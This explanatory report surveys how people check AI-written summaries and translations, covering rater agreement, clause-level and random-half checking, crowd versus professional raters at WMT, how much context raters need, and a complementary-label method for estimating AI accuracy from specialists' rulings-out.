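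Part of the improvement in agreement comes from how the scores are calculated. Suppose two people each reject six of a summary's 30 clauses, with no overlap. Both give the summary 80 points out of 100, so their scores match even though they disagree about 12 clauses. The whole-summary ratings for biomedical papers also used a five-point scale, on which even the smallest disagreement is large when converted to a 100-point scale.

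However, the annotators mostly agreed about individual clauses. All three gave the same answer for 82% of the clauses in the story summaries and 74% of those in the biomedical summaries, compared with 25% for random answers. This agreement matters more than the spread to an organiser who wants to use the weakest-link rule, because the rule depends on whether raters reject the same clause.

An average can hide one serious error, as with the bus report. A 30-clause medical summary that gets only the dose of a drug wrong scores 97. Krishna and colleagues gave every clause equal weight. They acknowledge that some clauses matter more than others, but point out that it is hard to settle on weights because people want different things from a summary. An organiser should at least keep the individual answers and report the rejected clauses next to the score.

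### Checking a random half

Judging every clause is slow, so Krishna and colleagues tested what would happen if each annotator judged only some of them. They took the judgements they already had, kept a different random half of the clauses for each annotator, and recalculated the scores.

They compared the two sets of scores with Kendall's tau, which measures how similarly two lists rank the same items. Tau is the share of summary pairs that the two lists put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders. Identical rankings give 1 and unrelated ones give about 0. When annotators checked half the clauses, tau was between 0.78 and 0.89, so the half check and the full check put about 89% to 95% of pairs in the same order. The spread between annotators was 30% to 40% larger than in the full check.

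The match is slightly inflated because each half check reuses answers from the full check. Still, checking half the clauses was enough to rank summaries reasonably well. When annotators judged 30% or fewer of the clauses in the biomedical summaries, their scores differed more than those of people who rated each summary as a whole.

Sampling works well when mistakes are common. Suppose 9 of a summary's 30 clauses are wrong, so its true score is 70. About 89% of the time, a random half of the clauses will include three to six of the wrong ones and give a score between 60 and 80. One person checking half the clauses is therefore enough to show that the summary is poor.

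If only one clause is wrong, a rater who reads a random half of the clauses has an even chance of missing it. With three such raters, there is a one in eight chance that nobody reads it and only an even chance that at least two people do, so a second rater often can't confirm what the first one found. If three raters each check a random 15 of 30 clauses, about four clauses go unread on average, whereas a planned assignment of the same 45 judgements would cover them all.

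Krishna and colleagues noted that partial checks might fail on summaries with very few errors, but said this wasn't a problem at the time because models' summaries contained many errors. It is more of a problem now because better models make fewer mistakes, and random samples are worst at catching rare ones.

### The reading behind each answer

These annotators were not typical recruits. Krishna and colleagues tested nine professional freelancers from the website Upwork on clauses, about half of which were correct, and hired the six who scored at least 85%. All six had degrees, and their experience included editing, proofreading and teaching. Three who were used to reading biomedical articles checked the scientific summaries.

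The researchers had first tried Mechanical Turk. They accepted only workers with the "Master's" qualification and an approval rate above 90%, but those workers scored 62% on the screening task, where guessing would get about 50%. Upwork freelancers with professional writing experience scored 90%. Agreement between raters (Fleiss' kappa) was 0.15 for the Mechanical Turk workers and 0.71 for the freelancers.

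The freelancers also had the entire source. When the researchers interviewed five of them, nearly all said they had needed to read the whole text to follow the plot and to know whom a pronoun referred to. This was especially necessary for wrong clauses, because a rater can accept a clause after finding one sentence that supports it but has to search the whole text to conclude that there is none.

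Dividing the clauses among raters therefore doesn't divide the reading, and it may increase the total work. In a separate test, annotators took a median of 116 seconds per clause for the first five clauses of a summary, but 41 seconds per clause overall, because they got to know the source as they went. At those speeds, one person would need about 21 minutes to check 30 clauses, while six people checking five each would need about 58 minutes in total. These totals are rough because they treat medians as averages.

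In a test by Krishna and colleagues, highlighting the relevant part of the source to cut the reading saved annotators almost no time overall and did not improve their accuracy. The researchers altered 50 clauses in story summaries to make them false and left 50 others alone. Annotators judged 93% of the clauses correctly without highlights and 92% with them, whether software or the researchers had chosen the highlights. The highlights did save time on the first few clauses. Several annotators said the highlights were least useful when the summary was wrong, and many preferred searching for keywords.

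More recent evidence is more favourable. *To Believe or Not To Believe* (Irons, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) reports a study at CSIRO, Australia's national science agency, in which people checked answers that an AI system had extracted from news articles about endangered animals. About 30% of the answers were false. Some participants had the full article, some had the three paragraphs that best matched the answer, and some had an AI model's explanation of the answer. People with the three paragraphs were faster than those with the full article and about as accurate. But Irons and colleagues think the full article may be better for checking more complex answers, such as a study's main finding.

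The articles were short and written for the public, and each answer was about one point, such as where the study took place. Such an answer is more like a single figure in the bus report than a clause about a character's motives. Raters can probably rely on extracts when one paragraph is enough to check a claim, but they need the full source when the claim depends on the whole text or on something being absent from it.

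### When raters agree and are still wrong

Agreement between raters is easy to measure, but it can be high even when they miss many errors. *STORYSUMM* (Subbiah, Ladhak and colleagues, 2024) collected 96 summaries of short stories that amateur writers had posted on Reddit. GPT-4, Claude 3 and some older models wrote the summaries. The stories averaged 767 words, so every checker could read a whole story in a few minutes.

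The researchers first asked raters for one verdict per summary. Four raters judged each summary, and it passed if at least three accepted it. Under this rule, 97% of summaries passed when the raters were Mechanical Turk workers and 64% when they were Upwork freelancers. The researchers themselves accepted 45%.

Three freelancers with access to the whole story then checked every sentence of each summary. A summary failed if at least two of them rejected the same sentence. This method combines voting on each sentence with the weakest-link rule across sentences. The freelancers agreed almost perfectly (Fleiss' kappa of 0.85) and failed 35 summaries.

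Subbiah and colleagues compared those answers with two other checks, rather than treating them as the truth as many researchers would have. In the first, three members of the team judged each summary and discussed it until they agreed. In the second, GPT-4 suggested possible errors, and three new freelancers considered each suggestion before giving a verdict. After removing the false alarms from the second check, the team counted 60 faulty summaries and 36 sound ones.

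| Who checked | Faulty summaries found, of 60 | Sound summaries rejected, of 36 |
|---|---|---|
| Three freelancers, sentence by sentence | 35 | 0 |
| Three researchers, after discussion | 43 | 0 |
| Three freelancers with GPT-4's suggestions | 50 | 15 |

The zeros result partly from the researchers' decision to count every error from the first two checks as real. Even so, sentence-by-sentence checking missed 42% of the errors in texts shorter than two pages, although the readers were skilled and had seen everything. No method found all 60 errors, and all three may have missed others.

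The errors people overlooked tended to involve small details or twists of meaning. In one story, a man turns a woman down and his husband then insults her, but the summary attributes both acts to the same man. In another, the narrator asks a woman to be his valentine, and the summary describes him as dreaming of love, but the end of the story reveals that he has lured her in to kill her and eat her heart. Such mistakes look obvious once pointed out, but three people reading the same way can all miss them.

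Another three freelancers with the same instructions would probably have missed many of the same errors, much as the captioning volunteers tended to miss the same words. Subbiah and colleagues recommend combining different kinds of checks and groups of people. GPT-4's suggestions revealed errors that nobody had thought to look for, but they also led people to reject sound summaries, so someone has to review the rejections.

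### Untrained workers and hotel descriptions

Crowd workers can also report errors that aren't there. The hotel search company trivago uses AI to write "highlights", short recommendations based on a hotel's description. For *Real-World Summarization* (2025), Schmidtová, Dušek and Mahamood recruited 124 people through Prolific, a website for finding research participants, to check 496 highlights against the hotels' descriptions. Two people checked each highlight and marked any words they thought were incorrect, misleading or impossible to check.

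The researchers took the usual precautions of running three pilot studies, accepting only native English speakers with good approval ratings, and offering a bonus for careful work worth more than half the basic pay. Each rater checked eight real highlights and two with planted errors. One planted error was a claim that a Dubai hotel had a view across the Hudson River to New Jersey.

Only 24% of the workers passed these attention checks. Workers often marked too much. When experts at trivago reviewed 60 of the marks, they found that 32 were not errors, 26 were errors that would cause little or moderate trouble, and two were errors serious enough that a customer might demand compensation.

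False alarms were more common when the hotel description was longer, although the highlights were always short. Schmidtová and colleagues suspect that workers marked a fact as an error when they couldn't quickly find it in the description, even though the instructions encouraged them to search the page. This suggests that dividing a report into short passages won't be enough to prevent false alarms if each rater still has to search long sources for the evidence.

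Two people checking the same highlight rarely marked the same words. Scoring one person's marks against the other's gives an F1 of 0.28 for the shorter descriptions and 0.34 for the longer ones, even when any overlap counts as a match. Discarding marks that only one person made, as the captioning software did with words, would remove most of the marks, including some that identified real errors.

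Asking raters an easier question may help. In an earlier set of 120 highlights, about 30 people each only had to say whether a highlight contained an invented fact, a contradiction, both or neither. Between 19 and 22 of the 30 passed the attention check. That check was a single obvious error, so the comparison is rough, but choosing one of four answers is clearly easier than deciding exactly which words are wrong.

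Schmidtová and colleagues spent almost £800 and concluded that crowd workers are unsuitable for tasks with long sources and possibly subjective judgements. The results from Upwork suggest a narrower conclusion, because screening people beforehand finds some who can do the work. However, those who pass are fewer and are not typical members of the public.

### Single claims against expert answers

People seem to do better when the claim is simple and the evidence is easy to find. *Efficiency and Effectiveness of LLM-Based Summarization of Evidence in Crowdsourced Fact-Checking* (2025) cites earlier misinformation research that found crowd workers judge truthfulness reliably, although their politics can influence them. That research was not about AI-written text, but the recruits in Jain and colleagues' experiment also judged most of Gemini's sentences correctly.

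Long factual answers are harder to check. *Can External Validation Tools Improve Annotation Quality for LLM-as-a-Judge?* (2025) reports that AI judges with fact-checking tools matched the correct answers more often than human annotators did. It suggests that time limits and tiredness may affect people, and cites evidence that they notice fewer factual errors in answers that sound confident.

*VeriTrail* (2025), which presents a method for finding unsupported claims in AI output, compared hired freelancers' labels with the researchers' own. The freelancers' majority answer became the final label for 81% of claims. The rest got the researchers' label because the freelancers lacked the necessary articles, reached no majority, misapplied the instructions, or missed evidence.

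The freelancers could also say when they were unsure. Their agreement, on a scale similar to Cohen's kappa, was 0.68 for claims on which nobody reported doubt and 0.38 for claims on which at least one person did. An organiser could let raters mark passages as doubtful, then send those passages to more people or to an expert, though this would miss mistakes that raters made confidently.

Better instructions can raise agreement too, as Ought had hoped. In *NewsBench*, Wilde, Fisher and colleagues (2026) asked specialists to sort the sources cited in AI-written news answers into six types, such as scholarly or journalistic. Agreement rose from 0.74 to 0.82 after the researchers refined the guidelines. They also told the specialists to judge a claim "false" only when evidence clearly contradicted it, and "true" when the evidence was ambiguous. Such a rule makes answers more consistent, but it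 also lets dubious claims pass.

Even trained people make careless mistakes when checking a sentence against a single short extract. In a 2024 evaluation run by the US standards agency NIST, trained assessors made nearly 11,000 checks on AI-written answers. For each check, they read a sentence and the passage it cited, usually 500 to 1,000 characters long, and decided whether the passage supported the sentence fully, partly or not at all. *Support Evaluation for the TREC 2024 RAG Track* (Thakur, Pradeep and colleagues, 2025) compared the assessors' judgements with GPT-4o's. They matched 56% of the time when the assessors worked alone and 72% when the assessors saw GPT-4o's judgement first.

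Thakur and colleagues then had another person judge 537 of the cases in which the assessor and GPT-4o disagreed. Where assessors had judged unaided, this person agreed with GPT-4o 51% of the time and with the assessor 31%. Assessors had sometimes overlooked support in the middle or at the end of a passage. One of them found no support for the statement that Taylor Swift and Joe Jonas were both 19 when they dated, although the passage gave both ages. These results depend on one extra judge and cover only disagreements, but they show that people given less to read may still not read it carefully.

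Even specialists' judgements are an unreliable standard for checking AI-written research reports. In *DeepFact*, Huang, Ribeiro and colleagues (2026) recruited PhD-level specialists who had published in the field they were checking. Each specialist chose the three reports they felt most confident about. A quarter of the claims they judged were hidden test claims whose answers the researchers already knew.

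The specialists judged 60.8% of the test claims correctly. About four in five of those claims were false, so rejecting every claim would have scored about 80%. The specialists must have accepted many claims that the researchers had deliberately made wrong. Huang and colleagues attribute the difficulty to the amount of literature a person has to search for each claim. Checking one claim can take hours, and a report may contain hundreds of claims.

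The specialists then reviewed the verdicts and evidence of three AI checkers in turn. When a checker disagreed with the current answer, the specialists decided which side had the better argument. Their accuracy rose to 80.4% after the first checker and 90.9% after the third. The first checker was right on about 73% of the claims, so the specialists and the AI did better together than either had alone. It corrected the specialists on 22.4% of the claims and misled them on 2.8%.

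In the experiment by Irons and colleagues, by contrast, people with an AI explanation were quick but caught fewer errors than the others. The difference may be that Irons and colleagues told their model to justify the answer, so most participants with a false answer saw only an argument in its favour. The specialists knew the subject and compared an AI checker's evidence with the reasons for an existing answer. Neither study tested whether untrained people could decide between competing arguments as the specialists did.

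### What fragments helped people see

Dividing a text into fragments can also help people check an AI judge. *EVALET* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2026) presents a tool in which an AI model picks out fragments of an output, labels what each one does, and rates it as good or bad by a given standard. In an explanation of T cells for a young child, for example, it might label a sentence about cells "shooting" as war imagery, which could be rated good for holding the child's attention but bad for age-appropriateness.

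Ten people who had developed or researched AI systems tried two versions of the tool. One showed labels, ratings and reasons for each fragment, while the other gave each output a single score and a paragraph of explanation. Participants used one version for 100 short horror stories and the other for 100 social media advertisements. They had 15 minutes per set to look for faults in the outputs and in the AI judge's evaluations.

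Participants found an average of 3.4 faults in the judge's evaluations when they saw fragments, compared with 2.3 when they saw only overall scores. With fragments, they had less to read for each decision and could compare how the judge had evaluated similar fragments from different outputs, which made its inconsistencies easier to notice. Without fragments, several participants ignored the judge and read the outputs themselves.

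However, participants did not find more faults in the outputs with fragments (2.7) than without (3.6), and the difference could be due to chance in such a small group. With fragments, they felt more confident that they could fix the faults they found. But they said that the fragments made them lose sight of the "bigger picture", such as a story's structure and coherence, and they often went back to the full outputs to compare them.

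The tool also gave every fragment the same weight, as Krishna and colleagues had done with clauses. In a separate test without human participants, its scores identified the better of two AI responses 80.1% of the time, compared with 75.5% for a judge that scored whole responses. But the tool sometimes gave too little weight to a fault that mattered more than all the others, or judged a sentence without regard to the question it answered. When someone asked how to stab a balloon to make it pop, the tool flagged several harmless sentences as dangerous.

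Kim, Lee and colleagues recommend starting with fragments to correct the judge, then reading whole outputs. Reading whole outputs also helps with passages that the judge never picks out. In a test on text with known errors, the judge found about 90% of the faulty sentences, so someone who read only the fragments would miss the other 10%.

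## Translations judged by the sentence and by the document

Translation researchers have measured what raters miss when they see only fragments of a text. They can show people the same translation as separate sentences or as a whole article and compare the judgements. They have also given the same translations to professional translators and to crowd workers, which helps separate the effects of missing context from those of limited skill.

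### The claim of human parity

In 2018 Hany Hassan and colleagues at Microsoft announced that their system had reached "human parity" in translating Chinese news into English. They meant that its average score did not differ significantly from that of professional translations. Bilingual crowd workers gave the scores, rating one sentence at a time, as was standard at the Conference on Machine Translation (WMT), where researchers compare translation systems every year.

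Läubli, Sennrich and Volk (2018), in *Has Machine Translation Achieved Human Parity?*, tested whether raters had missed a difference between the human and machine translations because they lacked context. A human translator can read the whole article before choosing words, but Microsoft's system translated each sentence separately. Raters who see only one sentence at a time can't credit the human translator for keeping the article consistent.

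The researchers used the human and machine translations that Hassan and colleagues had released. Each rater compared the two versions of 55 whole articles, which averaged about eight sentences each, and of 120 single sentences shown in random order. They chose the better version or called a tie. Four raters saw the Chinese text and judged which version expressed its meaning better. Four others saw only the translations and judged which was better English. All were professional translators, with 13.7 years of experience on average. To catch careless raters, the researchers scrambled the words of one version in some comparisons.

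| Question | What raters saw | Preferred the human | Preferred the machine | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Which expresses the meaning better? | Single sentences | 86 | 103 | 0.244 |
| Which expresses the meaning better? | Whole articles | 104 | 74 | below 0.05 |
| Which is better English? | Single sentences | 106 | 66 | below 0.01 |
| Which is better English? | Whole articles | 99 | 44 | below 0.001 |

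The p-value is the chance of a split at least this uneven if raters had no real preference. Even professionals, much like Microsoft's crowd workers, couldn't reliably tell the human translation from the machine's when they judged the meaning of single sentences. When they judged whole articles, they preferred the human translation. A better merging rule would not have corrected the sentence judgements, because a majority vote over them would have favoured the machine.

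Raters preferred the English of the human translations even when they judged single sentences. When they judged whole articles, fewer preferred the machine translations and more called a tie.

The experiment was small. Läubli and colleagues discarded the sentence judgements of four raters who had also read the articles those sentences came from, so each sentence result rests on about two translators. Agreement between raters was low, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.13 to 0.32. Still, chance alone would produce a shift as large as the one on meaning only a little over 1% of the time. That calculation assumes every judgement is independent, but several people judged the same articles, so the evidence is somewhat weaker than it looks.

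### One app with three names

One of the articles, only six sentences long, was about a new app called 微信挪车. The human translator called it "WeChat Move the Car" throughout, while the machine translation used "Twitter Move Car", "WeChat mobile" and "WeChat Move".

A rater who reads Chinese could reject "Twitter" from one sentence, because the original says WeChat. But "WeChat mobile" and "WeChat Move" both sound like real products, so an English reader needs to see at least two of the sentences to suspect that the names refer to the same app. The inconsistent naming is an error across parts, like the contradiction between the bus report's summary and its table.

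Missing context can also hide an error within a single sentence. *A Set of Recommendations for Assessing Human-Machine Parity in Language Translation* (2020) notes that raters don't always understand what an isolated sentence means, so they can miss a mistranslation. In *Pride and Prejudice*, for example, a request for the heroine's hand is an invitation to dance, but a rater who saw only that sentence might accept a translation that made it a marriage proposal.

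### Skill as well as context

All of Läubli and colleagues' raters were professionals, so their experiment shows the effect of context but not of skill. Freitag, Foster and colleagues (2021) provide the evidence on skill in *Experts, Errors, and Context*. They used the test texts from WMT's 2020 competition, which consisted of 1,418 short segments of English news for translation into German and 2,000 segments of Chinese news for translation into English. For each language pair, they compared ten translations of the full set. People produced three of the German translations and two of the English ones.

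Crowd workers scored every segment from 0 to 6, as did six professional translators per language pair. Six other professionals per pair marked individual errors using the Multidimensional Quality Metrics (MQM) system. A major error added 5 points, most minor errors added 1, and a segment too garbled to analyse added 25, so lower scores are better. Three MQM raters marked each segment, which produced more than 100,000 annotations in total. Raters in all three groups could scroll through the whole document.

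| | Crowd workers (0–6) | Professionals (0–6) | Professionals marking errors (penalty points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| **English to German** | | | |
| Two ordinary human translations | 5.31 and 5.20 | 5.16 and 4.90 | 0.75 and 0.91 |
| Reworded human translation | 5.04 | 4.32 | 1.41 |
| Best machine translation | 5.11 | 3.95 | 2.02 |
| **Chinese to English** | | | |
| Two human translations | 5.09 and 5.03 | 4.34 and 4.29 | 3.43 and 3.62 |
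| Best machine translation | 5.11 | 4.03 | 5.03 |

Both groups of professionals ranked every human translation above every machine translation. The crowd workers ranked the two ordinary German translations first and second, but they put a machine translation first in the other language pair and one of the human translations seventh out of ten.

Crowd workers also saw little difference between good and bad translations. Their scores for the best and worst German translations were 0.46 points apart, while the professionals' were 1.84 apart. One reason may be that, as Freitag and colleagues think, crowd workers prefer literal translations because they are easier to compare with the original. The crowd gave a low rank to the reworded translation, for which linguists had paraphrased an existing human translation as much as they could, while professionals could tell that the freer wording was correct.

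The comparison is imperfect because each segment got three scores from professionals but only one from the crowd. Extra scores reduce random error, but random error is unlikely to explain such a large difference when each translation has well over a thousand segments. It is also unclear how many crowd workers scrolled through the document.

Crowd workers were better at evaluating older machine translation systems, which made more obvious mistakes. Läubli and colleagues cite research which concluded that a crowd could evaluate systems from 2012, given proper quality control. As translations become more fluent, the remaining errors become harder for untrained people to notice, and the same is likely true of AI-written reports.

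Neither experiment compared untrained people with and without context, so it is unknown how much the full document would have helped Microsoft's crowd workers. Freitag and colleagues' results show only that a crowd with access to the document still fell short of the professionals' standard.

The two professional groups ranked the translations almost identically, but their scores for individual segments had a correlation of only about 0.5. One rater of the Chinese-to-English translations gave an average of 6.27 penalty points per segment and another gave 3.50, although they had similar shares of the work. Such differences largely cancel out in an average over 2,000 segments, but they would not under a weakest-link rule.

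### How WMT judges translations now

WMT has since moved away from isolated sentences and ordinary crowd workers. *Findings of the WMT25 General Machine Translation Shared Task* (Kocmi, Artemova and colleagues, 2025) describes the evaluation of 16 language pairs. Most annotators were professional translators or linguists, but for six pairs the organisers hired bilingual people with a strong record on an online work platform.

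For 14 of the language pairs, annotators saw several segments of a document on one screen. A segment was usually a paragraph or more, around 100 words long. Annotators also watched the video if the text came from one, and saw a screenshot if it was a social media post. In this method, called error span annotation, they marked each error as minor or major and then scored the segment from 0 to 100. Marking the errors first should make the score more reliable. For the other two pairs, professionals used MQM.

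The organisers measured agreement by having all annotators of a language pair judge the same segments. The correlation between their scores ranged from 0.17 for Maasai to 0.96 for Egyptian Arabic, with a median of about 0.5. For Chinese and Japanese, where the annotators were professional translators or linguists, the correlation was only 0.23 and 0.28.

How much the translations varied in quality probably explains part of this range. Average scores for the Arabic systems ran from 1.4 or less to 77, so annotators could easily agree on which translations were terrible. The Chinese systems all scored between 70 and 89, and nearly all the Maasai translations were unusable. People agree less when the outputs are about equally good or equally bad. An organiser checking a single competent AI report can therefore expect less agreement than in a study that mixes good and bad outputs.

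Annotators also made plain mistakes even where agreement was moderate. A researcher with translation experience re-examined the Serbian annotations, where the correlation was 0.57, and found that annotators had missed invented words and marked correct passages as errors. Some had penalised whole segments for using the Latin alphabet instead of Cyrillic, with scores anywhere from 10 to 90.

Annotators find it even harder to agree on exactly which words are wrong. *Large Language Models for Machine Translation Quality Annotation* (2026) cites results from WMT's 2025 competition for automatic evaluation, in which human annotators reached an F1 score of 47% for marking the characters that were wrong, while the best AI raters reached 9% to 13%.

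The organisers of WMT (2026) planned another change, in which annotators would compare several translations of the same document side by side, again with the surrounding document visible. *In the Blind* (Kanojia, Lo and colleagues, 2026) describes 3,277 documents. For 2,706 of them, annotators judged the translation against the original video or a screenshot instead of the text.

Zouhar, Grundkiewicz and colleagues (2026), in *Contrastive ESA*, tested the side-by-side method with professional translators on 38 English documents and their Japanese translations. Showing three translations at once instead of one cut the average time per segment from 77.8 to 53.7 seconds. The average gap between two people's scores for the same translation fell from 20 points to 17. But annotators also marked fewer errors, 1.5 per segment instead of 1.9. That may not matter when ranking systems, but it could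 matter to someone who wants to find every error. Zouhar and colleagues had no answer key to show whether the missing marks were real errors or false alarms.

Läubli and colleagues had assumed that professional translations were still better than the machine's, which is no longer generally true. In 2025, only 15 language pairs had a human translation, and it was in the top group for six of them. *Refined Assessment for Translation Evaluation* (2026) reports that machine translations are now more accurate than the human reference. Current systems can also process a whole document before translating it, so they should be less likely to give one app three names. But whichever translation is better, a rater who sees only one sentence still can't tell whether it fits the others.

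### How much context is enough

Raters may not need the whole text if they get a few neighbouring sentences or overlapping excerpts. Läubli and colleagues' results fit this, because their "whole documents" averaged only eight sentences. At WMT in 2025, an English news document averaged about 640 words and a speech transcript 145. A rater who gets one page of a long report sees about as much text as these annotators did. Läubli and colleagues' experiment is therefore a strong reason not to divide a report into single sentences, but a much weaker one not to divide it into pages.

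*On User Interfaces for Large-Scale Document-Level Human Evaluation of Machine Translation Outputs* (2021) describes a 2020 study of how much context raters need in different subject areas. For short documents such as news articles, the study recommended showing the whole document while people rate each segment. That recommendation doesn't cover documents as long as a 100-page report.

One compromise is to show raters the nearby text and let them look up the rest. *Reassessing Claims of Human Parity and Super-Human Performance in Machine Translation* (2020) re-examined results from WMT's 2019 competition. Its raters saw the original sentences immediately before and after the one they were judging, and had the whole original document in a separate file. An organiser could do the same with a long report, though raters would have to suspect a problem before looking for it in the full text.

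Freitag and colleagues found that, with a budget of 900 ratings, they could rank translation systems more accurately by using three consecutive sentences from each of many documents than by using longer stretches of fewer documents. They calculated this from existing ratings by people who could see the full documents, so the result shows how to spread ratings over a collection of texts, but it doesn't show that three sentences are enough context to judge a translation.

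WMT itself divides texts that are too long. For the two language pairs that used MQM in 2025, the organisers limited each document to 12 source sentences so that raters wouldn't get tired. They split fiction into pieces within that limit and treated each piece as a separate document. If a character's name changed between two pieces, a rater might never see both versions. Missing such an inconsistency matters less when ranking systems in a competition than when checking one important document.

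Giving raters overlapping passages would catch some of these errors. Suppose each rater gets 12 sentences, and the last three are also the next rater's first three. If two sentences are up to three apart, at least one rater sees both. If they are four to 11 apart, the same rater may or may not see both, and if they are 12 or more apart, no rater does.

Names and technical terms can be checked with less work. Software could list every translation of each one, and one person could check the list for inconsistencies without reading the document. The same method would work for the figures in a report, but not for a conclusion that contradicts an argument made 30 pages earlier in different words. To catch that, someone has to read both passages. Either one person reads everything, or the organiser assigns the parts so that for every pair of parts, at least one person reads both.

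## Specialists who can each rule out one answer

Reading two passages together doesn't help someone who lacks the knowledge to judge them. On hard questions even experts can lack it, because each knows only one field. A cardiologist may be sure that a patient doesn't have heart disease without knowing what the patient does have. Yin, Ishida and Sugiyama (2025), in *Towards Scalable Oversight via Partitioned Human Supervision*, propose using these ruled-out answers to measure how often an AI system is right. Their method divides the work by people's expertise instead of dividing a text or the questions about it.

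A complementary label names a category that an item does not belong to, whereas a full label gives the right answer. In *Learning from Complementary Labels* (2017), Ishida, Niu and colleagues introduced them as a cheaper way to train software to sort things into categories, since rejecting a wrong category should be easier than finding the right one in a long list. They also suggested asking crowd workers about one randomly chosen category at a time. Yin and colleagues put the same kind of question to specialists.

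### One specialist and one question

Suppose each question in a medical test has four possible answers: heart disease, digestive disease, nervous system disease or a tumour, with one specialist for each. For every question, the organiser picks a specialist at random and asks only whether the answer from their field is right. A yes gives a full label, and a no gives a complementary label. About a quarter of the questions reach the right specialist, so 400 questions yield about 100 full labels and 300 complementary ones.

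The AI system answers the same questions. Let K be the number of possible answers, A the AI's accuracy, and q the share of complementary labels on which the AI avoided the answer that the specialist ruled out. An AI that is right always avoids it. An AI that is wrong has picked one of K − 1 wrong answers, and the specialist is equally likely to have ruled out any of them, so the AI avoids the ruled-out answer with probability (K − 2)/(K − 1). Therefore

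q = A + (1 − A)(K − 2)/(K − 1) = (A + K − 2)/(K − 1)

Solving for A gives the estimate:

A = (K − 1)q − (K − 2)

An AI that gave the ruled-out answer on 67 of 1,000 four-answer questions has a q of 0.933, so its accuracy is 3 × 0.933 − 2, or about 0.80. A randomly chosen specialist catches only one wrong answer in three, so 67 ruled-out answers imply about 200 wrong answers in total.

### How many rulings-out replace a full label

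Because each clash stands for three wrong answers, a few extra clashes by chance change the estimate a lot. The variance, which measures this random scatter, is (A + K − 2)(1 − A)/n for n complementary labels and A(1 − A)/n for n full ones. Dividing one by the other shows that it takes

1 + (K − 2)/A

complementary labels to replace one full label. With four answers and an accuracy of 0.8, that is 3.5, so 350 rulings-out replace 100 full labels. Either set gives an estimate with a standard deviation of 4 percentage points. The cost rises steeply when there are more answers and the AI is often wrong. With 16 answers and an accuracy of 0.2, it takes 7,100 rulings-out to replace 100 full labels.

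The protocol produces both kinds of label, so Yin and colleagues estimate the accuracy from each kind separately and then take a weighted average, with more weight on the estimate that varies less by chance. For the 400 medical questions, the full labels would get about 54% of the weight, and the result would be as precise as one from 186 full labels. Another method, which finds the single accuracy that makes both sets of results most likely, gave nearly the same answers in the experiments.

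### Tests with simulated specialists

No specialists took part in those experiments. Yin and colleagues used questions with known answers, and software created all the labels from the answer keys. They say that collecting real judgements on tasks beyond human experts would have been too expensive. For the standard exam questions, the software ruled out a position in a shuffled list of options, which doesn't correspond to any field of expertise. The experiments therefore test the arithmetic with error-free labels.

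Two small OpenAI models, GPT-5 nano and (for the maths questions) GPT-4.1 nano, answered the exam questions. Each estimate below is an average of three runs, followed by the typical standard deviation within a run.

| Questions | Possible answers | Accuracy on the whole set | Full labels | As many complementary labels | Both kinds combined |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU-Pro (many subjects) | 10 | 78.0% | 78.3% ± 2.4 | 77.0% ± 8.0 | 78.0% ± 1.8 |
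| MedQA (medical exams) | 4 | 92.7% | 92.9% ± 1.5 | 92.7% ± 2.7 | 91.9% ± 1.1 |
| GPQA (graduate-level science) | 4 | 59.5% | 64.2% ± 4.4 | 59.2% ± 9.4 | 65.1% ± 3.3 |
| MATH (maths problems) | 5 | 44.2% | 47.6% ± 2.9 | 48.4% ± 7.7 | 44.9% ± 2.4 |

Each run used 300 full labels, or 120 for GPQA. The combined estimates also used K − 1 times as many complementary labels, which reduced the standard deviation by 18% to 25%. That is a modest improvement given the 2,700 extra labels used for MMLU-Pro. The combined estimates were closer to the whole-set accuracy for MMLU-Pro and MATH but further from it for MedQA and GPQA.

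Two other tests used categories that resemble real specialisms. In one, an AI sorted summaries of medical papers into five groups of conditions. Its estimated accuracy was 70.4% using full labels, 68.8% using complementary labels and 69.7% using both, each with a standard deviation of about one point.

In the other, the AI had to tell which of 16 industries a Japanese company belonged to from its financial report. With 496 reports, the protocol yields about 31 full labels and 465 complementary ones. The accuracy estimates were 19.4% from full labels, 10.8% from complementary labels and 18.0% from both, with standard deviations of 7.1, 16.5 and 6.5 points. It isn't surprising that the complementary labels added so little, because at such a low accuracy the cost formula makes all 465 worth only six or seven full labels. With 3,269 reports, the combined estimate was 22.6% and its standard deviation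 fell to 2.6 points.

### Using the labels to improve an AI agent

Yin and colleagues also used complementary labels to guide ADAS and AFlow, two programs that search for better ways to organise an AI system's work. The programs try many designs, score each on practice questions and build on the ones that do well. The researchers replaced the usual accuracy score with either q or the accuracy estimated from q. They used 120 practice questions (88 for GPQA), and the table shows how the resulting designs did on several hundred new questions.

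| Questions | ADAS, guided by q | ADAS, guided by estimated accuracy | AFlow, guided by q | AFlow, guided by estimated accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA | 47.2% | 42.4% | 47.2% | 47.2% |
| MATH | 88.1% | 84.2% | 86.5% | 86.8% |
| Medical summaries | 61.6% | 67.8% | 68.5% | 68.9% |

On the medical summaries, the best ADAS design first listed the medical principles in a text and then classified it. The best AFlow design wrote a review of the text, proposed several answers and chose the most consistent one. Yin and colleagues report that both programs beat seven hand-designed workflows. But they used the better of the two scores for each program, which favours their method, and those workflows involved no search. Some of the improvement may have come from trying many designs rather than from the specialists' signal.

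The researchers think the estimated accuracy did worse on hard questions because the formula magnifies random errors. That can't be the whole explanation. A design with a higher q also has a higher estimated accuracy, so both scores rank designs in the same order. The differences must come from how the search programs use the size of the scores, or from chance.

### When specialists make mistakes

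A specialist who rules out the right answer creates a false clash when the AI gave that answer, and the formula multiplies it by K − 1 like any other clash. Suppose 40 of the 1,000 complementary labels in the earlier example make this mistake. The AI is right 80% of the time, so 32 of the 40 create false clashes. Each counts as three wrong answers, and the estimate falls from 80% to about 71%, after allowing for the few real errors that the 40 labels would otherwise have caught. With ten possible answers, each false clash counts as nine wrong answers, and the same 40 mistakes lower the estimate to 52%.

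People make mistakes at about this rate. Wang, Mai and colleagues (2023), in *CLImage*, showed Mechanical Turk workers pictures of subjects such as cats and aeroplanes, each with four randomly chosen labels, and asked them to pick a label that was wrong. Between 2.8% and 5.2% of their choices were the right label. On one set of pictures with ten categories, the best training method produced software that was 64% accurate with error-free simulated labels but only 38% accurate with the workers' labels. Wang and colleagues found that the mistakes explained most of the gap.

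In Yin and colleagues' protocol, specialists can make this mistake only on cases from their own field. With four possible answers, they would have to reject one in eight of those cases to produce 40 such labels in 1,000. These mistakes become rarer as the number of possible answers grows, because fewer questions reach the right specialist.

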